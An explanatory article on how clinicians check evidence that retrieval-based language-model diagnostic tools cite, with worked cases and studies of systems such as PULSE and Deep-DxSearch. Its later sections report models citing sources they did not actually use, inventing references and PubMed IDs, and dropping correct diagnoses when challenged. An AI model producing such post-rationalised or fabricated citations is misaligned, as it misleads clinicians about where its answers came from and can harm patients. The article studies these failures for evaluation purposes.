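# Diagnosis with a language model when clinicians review the evidence it retrieves

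## What does it mean for a clinician to review evidence a language model has retrieved?

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Clinicians now use language models to help with diagnosis, among other tasks. They type in a patient's symptoms and test results and get back a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain those findings. Some products also search the medical literature, summarise the results and list the references beside the answer, so that the clinician can look at the evidence before deciding. One of them, OpenEvidence, received about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

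The references are meant to keep the judgement with the clinician. They may not, because journal citations can also make an answer seem credible enough to accept without reading further.

### One question, three ways of getting help

A 64-year-old woman went to her optometrist with a left-sided headache and blurred vision in her left eye. The optic disc was swollen, and within four hours she could make out only hand movements with that eye. This looks like giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that mostly affects people over 50. It is urgent: Rodriguez-Pla (2026), in *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis*, puts permanent blindness at 15–20% of untreated patients. Doctors who suspect it usually order two blood tests for inflammation, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) and C-reactive protein (CRP). Both of hers were normal. So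 the question for her doctor was whether a patient can have giant cell arteritis with a normal ESR and a normal CRP. (She did have it. Her doctors started steroids anyway, and a biopsy confirmed the disease five days later, as HCPLive's *Giant cell arteritis despite normal labs* recounts from a 2014 report in the *Lancet*.)

The doctor could search the literature herself, which helps up to a point. In two experiments described in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, access to a literature search raised the share of clinical questions that participants answered correctly from 29% to 50% and from 32% to 46%. But searching is slow. Answering one question from raw MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, can take a clinician 30 minutes on average, according to *Text summarization as a decision support aid*, while *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues,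 2021) puts the time a clinician can spare at two or three minutes. Clinicians therefore usually skip the search or don't finish it. A meta-analysis of 11 studies, covered by Becker's Hospital Review in *Clinicians Pursue Only Half of Clinical Questions Raised at Point-of-Care*, found that clinicians pursued 51% of their questions and found answers to 78% of those, which leaves about 60% of all questions unanswered.

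The doctor could also ask a language model that gives only an answer. Suppose it correctly replies, within seconds, that a small share of patients have normal tests. Nothing on the screen distinguishes this reply from a hallucination, which is a false or made-up statement or reference that a model presents as fact. The doctor has only her memory to check the reply against, and she asked because she didn't remember the answer.

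A clinician could also ask a model that answers with sources. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the language model's prompt before it answers. If the system fetches several papers, the model also has to do some evidence synthesis, which means combining their findings into one account of what they show for a question or patient. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) built and tested PULSE, a research system that works roughly this way for hormone disorders. Its language model proposes diagnoses and then refines them with papers from PubMed, the free public search engine for MEDLINE.

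This third option takes seconds, like the second, and leaves a trail, like the first. But if the doctor had done the search herself, she would have read at least a few abstracts and probably noticed which patients each study covered. Now she has to look for that information deliberately.

### What showing the evidence is for

Externalised evidence is evidence presented with a summary for the clinician to inspect, instead of remaining inside the model. She can check it and use it to justify her decision to a colleague or the patient, which she could not do just by saying that the software suggested it. It should also give her reason to trust or doubt the particular answer, since a large study of patients like hers should influence her more than a single case report.

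That last purpose matters because clinicians can follow a model when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). Huang and colleagues saw both with PULSE. Some physicians gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's incorrect one, and some kept their own incorrect diagnosis after the system had shown them the correct one. Much of the worry concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts it. Time pressure and heavy workloads lead hospitals to buy these tools, but AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that these conditions also make automation bias more likely.

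The idea of answering clinical questions from published research is much older than language models. It comes from evidence-based medicine, which taught doctors to search the literature at the bedside and to rank systematic reviews and randomised trials above isolated case reports. Medical students still learn to phrase a question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome so that they can search for an answer. Hou and colleagues built their 2021 prototype around that scheme. It matched long clinical questions to reports of clinical trials and picked out the four elements in each abstract, so that a doctor could quickly see whether a trial concerned patients like hers.

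Researchers working on AI decision support had mostly tried to help doctors judge a model's suggestion by explaining how the model itself worked or what data had gone into it. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that such explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. It also found that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

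Hou and colleagues had proposed, with their prototype, showing doctors the relevant literature instead of explaining the model's internals. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, developed that idea and tested it with clinicians. "A doctor's primary job is not to learn how AI works," Qian Yang, the lead author and a co-author of the 2021 paper, said in the university's press release, *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague* (Newswise). Her team first interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians and found that when doctors disagree, they look up studies and argue about how good each one is and how closely it fits the case. So the team built a prototype that showed the patient's history and test results on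 one side of the screen and the AI's suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies, each with a short summary. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, found and summarised the studies. Yang told Healio that the team had made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care (*AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague*, 2023).

Yang and colleagues wanted the literature in their 2023 prototype to expose weak suggestions as well as support strong ones. GPT-3 looked up evidence about suggestions from a separate predictive tool. In a system like PULSE, one language model both proposes the diagnosis and incorporates the evidence into it, so the evidence is a less independent check than it was in the prototype.

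In interviews, the doctors liked the prototype. They found the studies intuitive and preferred them to an explanation of how the AI works. The interviews don't show whether the prototype would have helped them reject more of the AI's errors. The press release's headline was about *gaining* doctors' trust, while the paper's title uses the word *calibrate*. Those are different goals, and a display of citations could easily gain doctors' trust without calibrating it.

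### Three levels of review

"Checking the evidence" can mean anything from clicking a link to redoing the whole analysis. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, separates three steps, each harder than the one before:

1. Source: does the cited source exist, and does it contain what the model attributes to it?
2. Interpretation: has the model interpreted the source properly, including whom the study covered, what it measured and how strong the finding is?
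3. Conclusion: does the answer follow from all the evidence taken together, and does it fit this patient?

Go back to the woman with the headache, and suppose the model answers that 4% of patients with giant cell arteritis have a normal ESR and CRP, citing *Utility of erythrocyte sedimentation rate and C-reactive protein* (2012). At level 1 the doctor opens the abstract. The paper exists. It covers 764 patients who had a biopsy of the temporal artery between 2000 and 2008. The biopsy was positive in 177 of them, and seven of the 177 had normal results on both tests. Seven out of 177 is 4%, so the citation holds up, and the check took perhaps a minute. (Small slips do turn up at this level, and not only from machines. The web address of HCPLive's article credits the case to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, although it appeared in the *Lancet*.)

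At level 2 she has to check what the 4% is a percentage of, which is patients with the disease. It is the share of them who had normal tests. The chance that a patient with normal tests has the disease is a different number, though the two are easy to confuse. To calculate it, she would need to know how many of the 587 patients with negative biopsies also had normal tests. If 50 did, the chance would be 7 in 57, or about 12%. If 200 did, it would be 7 in 207, or about 3%. A model that wrote "with normal markers, the probability of giant cell arteritis is 4%" would be citing a real figure from a real paper but misstating what it means.

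The same abstract is easy to misread in other ways. About 16% of the biopsy-positive patients had a normal ESR and about 13% had a normal CRP, so a summary that replaces "both tests normal" with "a test normal" changes the figure three- or fourfold. The study also covers only people whose doctors went ahead with a biopsy. It leaves out anyone whose doctor decided against a biopsy after seeing two normal results, and some of those people may have had the disease.

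Level 3 brings in everything else. Rodriguez-Pla reports normal markers in 4–20% of biopsy-proven cases, with most studies at 7–10%, and the case report *A rare case of ocular giant cell arteritis with bilateral orbital inflammation* gives 10–15%. Steroids and tocilizumab, a drug that blocks an inflammatory signal, both suppress these markers, so if the patient already takes one of them for something else, normal results are much weaker evidence against the disease. A few days of unnecessary steroids would also do far less harm than losing sight in an eye. A model could cite all these papers accurately and still leave this patient worse off by concluding that the disease is unlikely and advising the doctor to look elsewhere.

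Huang and colleagues describe real errors of this type. PULSE tended to move from a common condition to a rarer or more elaborate one without evidence that distinguished the two, for example from familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, to its much rarer homozygous form. The doctor would not find that mistake by following the links, and has to ask what finding in this patient favours the rarer diagnosis. The editors of *JAMA* made a similar point in an October 2026 editorial, according to a summary in *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical site. They wrote that a reference does not guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

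Reading the model's own explanation is not a reliable shortcut for the doctor. Ashoo points out that the model generates the explanation too, so it may be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Asking the model to reconsider is no better. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", with no new clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy overall because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. The paper's list of what a clinician should verify includes omissions, which are the hardest part of level 3 because the clinician can't open a study that the system didn't retrieve.

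Ashoo also asks why a doctor would use the model at all if, to check it, she has to read the studies, interpret them and reach her own conclusion. The best reply is that the model still saves her the work of finding the studies, and may add a diagnosis to the list that she would have missed. But it saves the most work at level 1 and less at higher levels.

### Three jobs called "in the loop"

The level a clinician reaches depends a good deal on her job. People use the phrase "in the loop" for at least three different jobs.

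A clinician can review the evidence a language model retrieves in three ways. In the first, she uses it to make her own decision. For example, she examines a patient, suspects giant cell arteritis, looks up what normal blood tests mean, and then decides on a diagnosis. In the second, the system gives her a finished answer, such as "giant cell arteritis unlikely", with references, and she accepts, edits or rejects it. In the third, she only monitors the system after it has acted, for example by giving the patient a routine appointment instead of an urgent one. She reviews either the cases it flagged or a sample.

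Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make finer distinctions, with five roles for the user that range from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their main argument, that designers can choose the user's role separately from how capable the AI is, applies well to medicine. A hospital could pair the same model with any of the three jobs.

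The usual wording hides that choice. AHRQ uses "human-in-the-loop" to describe clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output as "the final filter". In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), the term most often means that a radiologist reviews and edits the AI's output before it enters the patient's record. Both sources use the term approvingly. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) keeps "in the loop" for review before use and calls monitoring after the fact "human-on-the-loop". This is a sensible distinction, though looser usage tends to drop it.

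A clinician who decides starts roughly at level 3, because she already has a view of the patient that the evidence can confirm or contradict. A clinician who approves starts from the model's answer, and naturally checks first whether the references are real. She can stop there and still count as having reviewed the answer. Others can't easily tell that she stopped. Poursoltan and colleagues note that a reviewer who changes very little may have an accurate model or may not be looking hard enough. A clinician who monitors may never see the patient.

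The clinician's job can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Di Palma and colleagues argue that a clinician cannot meaningfully oversee a system if her organisation gives her neither the information nor the time to inspect its output. A doctor can open one abstract and confirm one number in the two or three minutes that Hou and colleagues allow for a search. She is then approving an answer, even if her hospital lists her as the person who made the diagnosis.

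## How does a system find, summarise and cite evidence for a diagnosis?

The system chooses which diagnoses to look up, which papers to fetch and which parts of them to keep before a doctor opens an abstract. Some of the errors she has to catch at levels 2 and 3 start with those choices.

### Ranking passages by similarity

In basic RAG, most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. The developers cut their documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model, a program that turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, cut 22,135 articles from Turkish hospital websites into 206,166 passages this way. When a question arrives, the same program turns it into a vector $q$, and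 the system compares $q$ with the vector $d$ of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

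Real vectors have hundreds of entries, none with a plain meaning. Suppose a vector had only three, measuring how much a text concerns calcium, bed rest and cancer. A doctor describes a patient with high calcium, several weeks in bed and some weight loss, and the program encodes this as (3, 2, 1). If the doctor forgets to mention the bed rest, the program encodes the description as (3, 0, 1).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to full question | Similarity without bed rest |
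|---|---|---|---|
| Case report: high calcium after long bed rest | (3, 3, 0) | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Review: high calcium in cancer | (3, 0, 3) | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Guide to preventing bedsores | (0, 3, 0) | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first score, for example, is 15 / (√14 × √18). The system puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the prompt that the language model answers. With *k* = 2, the prompt includes the case report and the cancer review whether or not the bed rest is mentioned. With *k* = 1, leaving out the bed rest means the prompt includes only the cancer review.

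Vectors can match texts that share no words, such as a question about "glycaemic control" and an abstract about "blood glucose management" (Bâra and Oprea, 2026, *Too much evidence, too little time*). But a high score means only that the topics are similar. The abstract might cover the right drug but the wrong age group, so Bâra and Oprea use a language model to check the high-scoring abstracts against the case, which typically removes another 15–30% of them.

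### The five phases of PULSE

PULSE, the system for hormone disorders, sends keyword searches to PubMed instead of ranking passages by vector similarity. Much of its design is for deciding what to search for. Huang and colleagues write $\mathcal{C}$ for the clinical case and $f_{\text{LLM}}$ for the language model.

1. Generating hypotheses: $\mathcal{H}_r = f_{\text{LLM}}(\mathcal{C}, n, T_{\text{LLM}})$. The model reads the case and lists *n* possible diagnoses in order. It does this for eight rounds, numbered *r*. The temperature $T_{\text{LLM}}$ controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and a setting of 1.0 makes the lists differ from round to round.
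2. Grouping: $\mathcal{D}_{\text{top}} = f_{\text{LLM}}(\mathcal{H}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{H}_8, m)$. The model merges different names for the same disease and keeps the *m* = 10 candidates that came up most consistently.
3. Retrieval: $\mathcal{E}_i = \text{PubMedQuery}(d_i)$. For each candidate $d_i$, PULSE combines the disease name with terms such as "clinical features" and "case report". It favours papers from the last 15 years and takes the top 20 abstracts, so ten candidates bring in up to 200.
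4. Summarising: $\mathcal{E}_{\text{final}} = \text{Summarize}(\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}, \mathcal{C})$. The model reads all the abstracts alongside the case and writes up only the findings it considers relevant to this patient.
5. Refining, which produces $\mathcal{D}_{\text{final}}$. With the temperature down at 0.1, the model combines the case, the summary and the ten candidates into a main diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives.

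### An invented patient with high calcium

The patient in this example and everything PULSE does with him are invented, but the type of mistake is real. Huang and colleagues found that alarming results, such as a mass or a severely abnormal blood test, biased PULSE towards diagnosing cancer, and they name high calcium from immobilisation as a condition it could misread in this way.

When someone stops moving for weeks, their bones bear less weight, so the body breaks bone down faster and calcium can build up in the blood. This is called immobilisation hypercalcaemia. The level of parathyroid hormone (PTH), which normally raises calcium, drops in response. The calcium often returns to normal once the patient is moving again, according to the case report *Unmasking Latent Primary Hyperparathyroidism in Guillain-Barré Syndrome*. Among hospital patients, cancer is the leading cause of high calcium,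 according to the review *Disorders of Calcium Metabolism*. The tumour usually raises calcium by releasing PTH-related protein (PTHrP), which acts on the body as PTH does. PTH is typically low when cancer is the cause too, so a low PTH doesn't tell the two conditions apart.

The patient is a 58-year-old former smoker who broke his pelvis and both thigh bones in a car crash. He has been in bed for seven weeks and has lost 6 kg. His calcium was normal on admission and is now 3.2 mmol/L, well above the usual upper limit of about 2.6. His PTH is low, and nobody has measured his PTHrP. A scan on the day of the crash showed a 7 mm nodule in one lung. He has immobilisation hypercalcaemia.

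In phase 1, PULSE produces eight lists of, say, five diagnoses each. Cancer is on all eight, under the names "hypercalcaemia of malignancy", "paraneoplastic hypercalcaemia" and "occult lung cancer". Immobilisation is on five, usually in fourth place. Phase 2 merges the names for cancer and ranks cancer first among the ten candidates and immobilisation fourth. Phase 3 sends ten queries, such as "hypercalcemia of malignancy" AND ("diagnosis" OR "clinical features" OR "case report"), and retrieves 200 abstracts.

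In phase 4 the model looks for overlap with the patient. The cancer abstracts mention high calcium, low PTH and weight loss, and he has all three. The immobilisation abstracts mention high calcium, low PTH and long bed rest, and he has all of those as well. Both sets go into the summary. Two details don't: one abstract describes calcium that began to climb some weeks after the patient stopped walking, and another recommends measuring PTHrP before looking for a tumour. Phase 5 then produces something like this for the doctor:

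> The main diagnosis is hypercalcaemia of malignancy, probably from lung cancer. Severe hypercalcaemia with suppressed PTH, weight loss, a smoking history and a lung nodule is consistent with this, and malignancy is the most common cause of hypercalcaemia in hospital patients. The alternatives are (2) immobilisation hypercalcaemia, (3) multiple myeloma and (4) sarcoidosis. The sources are six PubMed abstracts, with links.

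The supporting statements are all true. If the doctor opens the review cited for the claim about hospital patients, she will find that the review supports the claim, which completes level 1. At level 2 she might notice that the claim covers hospital patients in general, few of whom have spent seven weeks lying still. At level 3 she has to ask which of his findings favour cancer over immobilisation. The low PTH fits both, and weight loss is unsurprising after such injuries. Only the smoking and a small nodule favour cancer, while his calcium was normal when he arrived and rose while he lay in bed, which favours immobilisation. The admission blood test, already in the case, does more to separate the two diagnoses than any of the six links. She would order a PTHrP test and still have someone follow up the nodule.

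Simply tuning the system towards immobilisation wouldn't help either. In the real case report, the doctors first suspected immobilisation as the cause in a patient paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. But latent primary hyperparathyroidism, an overproduction of PTH, was also involved, as the report's title shows.

### What the doctor cannot see

PULSE runs one search for each diagnosis in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{top}}$ and no others. For the invented patient, that list included immobilisation. If immobilisation had come up in only one round and phase 2 had dropped it, PULSE would not have searched for it. An abstract fetched for another candidate might have mentioned it by chance. The doctor would have seen the same six genuine references, with no sign that a search was missing.

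The eight rounds and the high temperature are meant to make such gaps rarer. Over 82 cases, PULSE named 270 different diseases, compared with 209 for the senior specialist in the study. The correct diagnosis was still missing from its final four in 17 cases. The model may never have proposed some of these diagnoses, and may have proposed others but later discarded them. Generating more hypotheses would address the first problem, while the second would require better weighing of evidence. *HYPER* (2026), which describes another system that steers its searches by a provisional answer, warns that a preference for common diagnoses could leave rare diseases with too little evidence.

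A doctor who reviews output like the example above can't see:

- The rejected hypotheses. Forty entries became ten candidates and then four. She can't tell whether immobilisation came a close second or a distant one, or what else PULSE looked up and dropped.
- The papers it didn't retrieve. PULSE takes 20 abstracts per diagnosis, prefers recent ones and doesn't read full articles. Doctors first described immobilisation hypercalcaemia in 1941, so the older literature on it is at a disadvantage.
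- What the summary left out. Here that was the timing of the rise in calcium and the advice about PTHrP. She could recover both by reading the abstracts, if the right ones were among the six.

The program holds the rejected hypotheses and all 200 abstracts while it runs, so a designer could at least let her see those.

A system can depend less on the model's first guesses if it searches on the patient's case before searching on diagnoses. The system in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) first retrieves background literature for the case as a whole. Later it runs a single query to distinguish between all the candidate diagnoses, with instructions that discourage listing their names. For the man with the broken pelvis, the query might be "high calcium with low PTH, distinguishing causes", which seems much more likely to find PTHrP than ten separate searches on ten diseases. In *DynamicDx* (2026),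 a study of diagnosis from video, a list of causes drawn from retrieved literature contained the true cause far more often than the model's own list did. Each list also included the true cause in some cases where the other did not, which is a reason to use both.

### Searching while reasoning

PULSE follows the same five phases for every patient, whatever the search turns up. Deep-DxSearch, which Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, built and tested, decides what to do next after each result. It has five possible actions:

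- *reason* about what it has so far
- *lookup* a disease in a set of 16,371 profiles of typical symptoms
- *match* the patient's findings against 155,442 records of earlier patients
- *search* PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia and textbooks in free text
- *diagnose*, which ends the run

At step *t*, the model receives the case and every earlier action and result, a history that Zheng and colleagues write as $S_{t-1}$. It chooses an action and writes the text that goes with it, such as a query. The result is added to the history, and the model chooses again.

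The *match* action matters most when the model has not proposed the correct diagnosis. Given "high calcium, low PTH, weeks of bed rest", it could return the record of an earlier patient with immobilisation hypercalcaemia even if the model had not proposed that condition. When Zheng and colleagues removed the patient records, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on common diseases and 4.1 on rare ones, more than when they removed either of the other two collections.

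The model learned this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model earns points for a correct diagnosis and for good searching. Finding an earlier patient with the right diagnosis earns 0.5, minus 0.1 for each *match* action, with at most 0.3 deducted, so succeeding at the second attempt earns 0.3. The model loses this reward if it repeats a search without changing at least two of the patient's findings. It also earns points for free-text searches that return the name of the correct disease, and is penalised for taking the same sequence of steps too often.

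Training changed how the model searched. Before it, the 20 most similar patient records included one with the correct diagnosis in 25.8% of cases, and afterwards in 60.4%. Removing the rewards for finding evidence cost 6.6 points of accuracy on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones. Access to the library did much less by itself. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, went from 18.8% to 24.0% on common diseases when it could use the same collections, while Deep-DxSearch reached 42.2%. (It runs on a different underlying model, so training doesn't account for the whole difference.)

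A doctor using Deep-DxSearch can read its log of actions, including unsuccessful searches, and so can see some of what PULSE's final answer leaves out. Reading the log takes time, and three physicians gave the system 2.0 out of 5 for time efficiency, against 4.0 for DeepSeek-R1, which answers without a search log. The log is also incomplete, because a separate language model condenses the fetched documents before Deep-DxSearch reads them. Deep-DxSearch decides for itself when to stop, and it can stop too soon. Of 108 rare-disease cases in which the right answer was missing from its top five, reviewing physicians attributed 31 to a premature conclusion.

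### Ranking conflicting claims before the summary

Both systems leave the weighing of evidence to a language model, which can smooth over a disagreement between papers without anyone noticing. Bâra and Oprea's system, SCEPTER, does much of the weighing in explicit steps before it writes the summary. A language model breaks each abstract into single claims, such as "treatment A reduces symptom B", and each claim gets three scores between 0 and 1:

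- *R*, how well the claim applies to this patient
- *V*, how sound the study is, multiplied by a weight for its design, from 1.00 for a meta-analysis down to 0.35 for a case report and 0.25 for expert opinion
- *E*, how much literature the search found on the hypothesis, with extra credit for recent papers

SCEPTER flags two claims as contradictory when they share a topic but point in opposite directions. It then drops any claim if another is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The remaining claims form what is called the Pareto front in optimisation.

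Invented scores for the man with the broken pelvis show what this adds. A case report on immobilisation fits him closely (*R* = 0.95), but the discount for case reports lowers *V* to about 0.32, and *E* is only 0.30 because there are few papers on the subject. A large cohort study on cancer fits him less well (*R* = 0.60) but has *V* = 0.63 and *E* = 0.80. SCEPTER's weighted average, 0.4*R* + 0.2*E* + 0.4*V*, gives the case report 0.57 and the cohort study 0.65. A system that kept only the top-scoring claim would drop immobilisation. The Pareto front keeps both claims because the case report has the higher *R* and the cohort study has the higher *E* and *V*.

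The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. *E* measures how much researchers have published about a hypothesis, which depends largely on how common the condition is and how much funding it attracts. A rare condition known mainly from case reports loses points on both *E* and *V*, so it needs a high *R*, which a language model assigns, to compensate.

SCEPTER's summary must include a section on contested evidence and another on gaps, and each recommendation must trace back to a claim and a paper. This lets a doctor see when two studies disagree, which PULSE's design doesn't guarantee. The summary still leaves out much of the literature. Across 150 cases, the system went from an average of 576 papers to 53, then to 7 claims and 3 recommendations. Those numbers measure how much SCEPTER compresses the literature, but not whether it keeps the right diagnosis.

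### Evidence used and evidence attached

The papers cited beside an answer may not have helped to produce it. A language model is trained on a great deal of medical text, so it can generate an answer from that training and then cite whichever retrieved paper agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the claim (citation support), and *faithful* if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A doctor who reads the source can check whether the citation is correct, but not whether it is faithful.

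Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when the retrieved passages contain the same fact, and whether they cite the passages anyway. They took general-knowledge questions where a fact, usually a date, appeared both in the model's answer and in the passages. They changed the date throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims came from memory, and within one family of models the share tended to rise with size. The four largest models put citations on 89–100% of the claims from memory, about as often as on the rest. Automated checks of citation support were no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory. The percentages are rough because they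 depend on how far the date is moved. For one model, the share from memory was 8.5% when the date moved by a few years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a model's citations by copying four words of its answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still available. About one citation in seven moved this way on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and about one in eleven on a third. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search systems trained by reinforcement learning to get answers right, and found their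 citations no more faithful than those of the model they started from. This result may not apply to Deep-DxSearch, because its training does reward finding evidence. But it rewards the model for retrieving a document that names the right disease, whether or not the model relies on that document.

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researches each option in a multiple-choice question and writes a cited report on the evidence for and against it. A radiologist judged the retrieved material clinically relevant for 48 of 104 questions. GPT-5, one of the 25 models tested, answered 92 questions correctly, including 47 for which the material was not judged relevant. The radiologist failed a report for any off-topic content, so some of the failed reports may still have helped.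 Even so, for about half of GPT-5's correct answers, the report does not reliably show where the answer came from.

A model can also cite papers from memory, without searching. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told three models without retrieval to give a PubMed ID for every clinical claim about certain nerve and muscle diseases. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 577 IDs, of which 88 matched papers in the right field, 455 matched real papers on other subjects, and 34 matched no paper.

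PULSE retrieves abstracts, but its fifth phase takes in both the summary and ten candidate diagnoses that the model chose before reading any abstracts. The model could keep its original first choice and include the abstracts without using them to decide. Running phase 5 again without the summary, or with another patient's summary, would test whether the diagnosis changes. *DynamicDx* includes a similar control, in which giving the models an equally long list of *unrelated* causes reproduced much of the accuracy gain from the retrieved list. Part of the benefit may therefore come from prompting the model to consider more possibilities, regardless of what is in the literature.

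The same method works on the facts of the case. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes removing only one group of findings and scoring the candidate diagnoses again. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, lowered two models' confidence in that diagnosis and changed the top choice of one of them. A doctor could try a crude version by deleting the 7 mm lung nodule from the invented patient's case and asking PULSE again. If cancer dropped to third place, she would know how much its ranking had depended on the nodule.

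A good study is good evidence however the model found it, but the way the model used it affects how much the clinician can infer from the agreement between the answer and its sources. If the papers shaped the answer, different papers could have led to a different one, so the agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If the model chose cancer first and then picked abstracts that fit, she would see six abstracts in agreement whether or not the man had cancer. In that case, the best paper on immobilisation would help her more than a seventh one on cancer.

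## Can the retrieved evidence be trusted?

A doctor who opens a citation needs the paper to exist and to support the claim it is cited for. She also needs the search to have found the papers that matter, and the diagnosis to follow from them. Most evaluations don't test all of this. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. Only 47 tested the search separately from the answer, and only 22 checked in fine detail whether the evidence supported what the model wrote.

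### Invented references

Models that write references from memory often make them up. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three models in March 2026 with web search turned off, asking each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries. Of the 300 references, 85 matched no existing paper and another 80 had mistakes such as a wrong author or year. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. A missing identifier was a weak warning sign, since 54% of the invented references lacked one, compared with 26% of the rest.

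Retrieval removes most of this problem, because the model can copy its references from the documents in the prompt. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reported that models without web access gave working links only 40–70% of the time, while GPT-4 with a search engine did not invent links. But a model given retrieved documents can still add other references. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, found that 11% of GPT-4o's references matched nothing the search had returned, compared with 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They looked up a sample of these extra references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. If the sample was typical, about one in 70 of all GPT-4o's references and one in four of Llama's were untraceable.

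Wrong identifiers are the easiest failure to fix. A program can look up every identifier in PubMed and compare the titles before the doctor sees the answer. Checking only that the identifier exists would not be enough, because most of the PubMed IDs that Ahmed and colleagues got from Claude Opus 4.6 belonged to real papers on other subjects.

### Real references that do not support the claim

SourceCheckup is the best-known audit of whether cited sources support a model's answers. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this automated method to seven models and 800 medical questions. The method splits each answer into statements, pairs them with the cited sources and checks whether the sources support them. This produced about 58,000 pairs. In the 2024 version of the work, the method's verdicts matched the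 consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, so the results are good estimates but not exact.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one. This suggests that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain answers. If about half the answers have none, roughly 60% of the statements in the other half must be unsupported, assuming answers are of similar length. A doctor who spent a minute checking one random statement in each answer would then catch about 60% of the faulty answers.

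In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, alongside o3-mini and GPT-3.5. The models assessed clinical trials rather than patients. Each model read the reports of 97 randomised trials, answered a standard set of questions about risk of bias, such as whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups properly, and explained each answer. A search program then found the five passages in the trial report that best matched each answer, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it.

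Only 60–65% of the answers had support in the text, though the models were usually right about the direction of the bias. After Liang and colleagues collapsed the overall ratings into two categories, GPT-5 matched the human reviewers on every trial, but only about 63% of its ratings had support in the text. So agreement with experts is a poor guide to whether a doctor could trace the reasoning.

The 35–40% without support probably overstates hallucination. Support rose steadily as the judge saw one, three and then five passages, so some of the missing evidence was presumably elsewhere in the report. An answer like "the report doesn't explain how participants were assigned" also has no sentence in the report to quote as support. But GPT-5 was judging its own output, which could make the figure too low.

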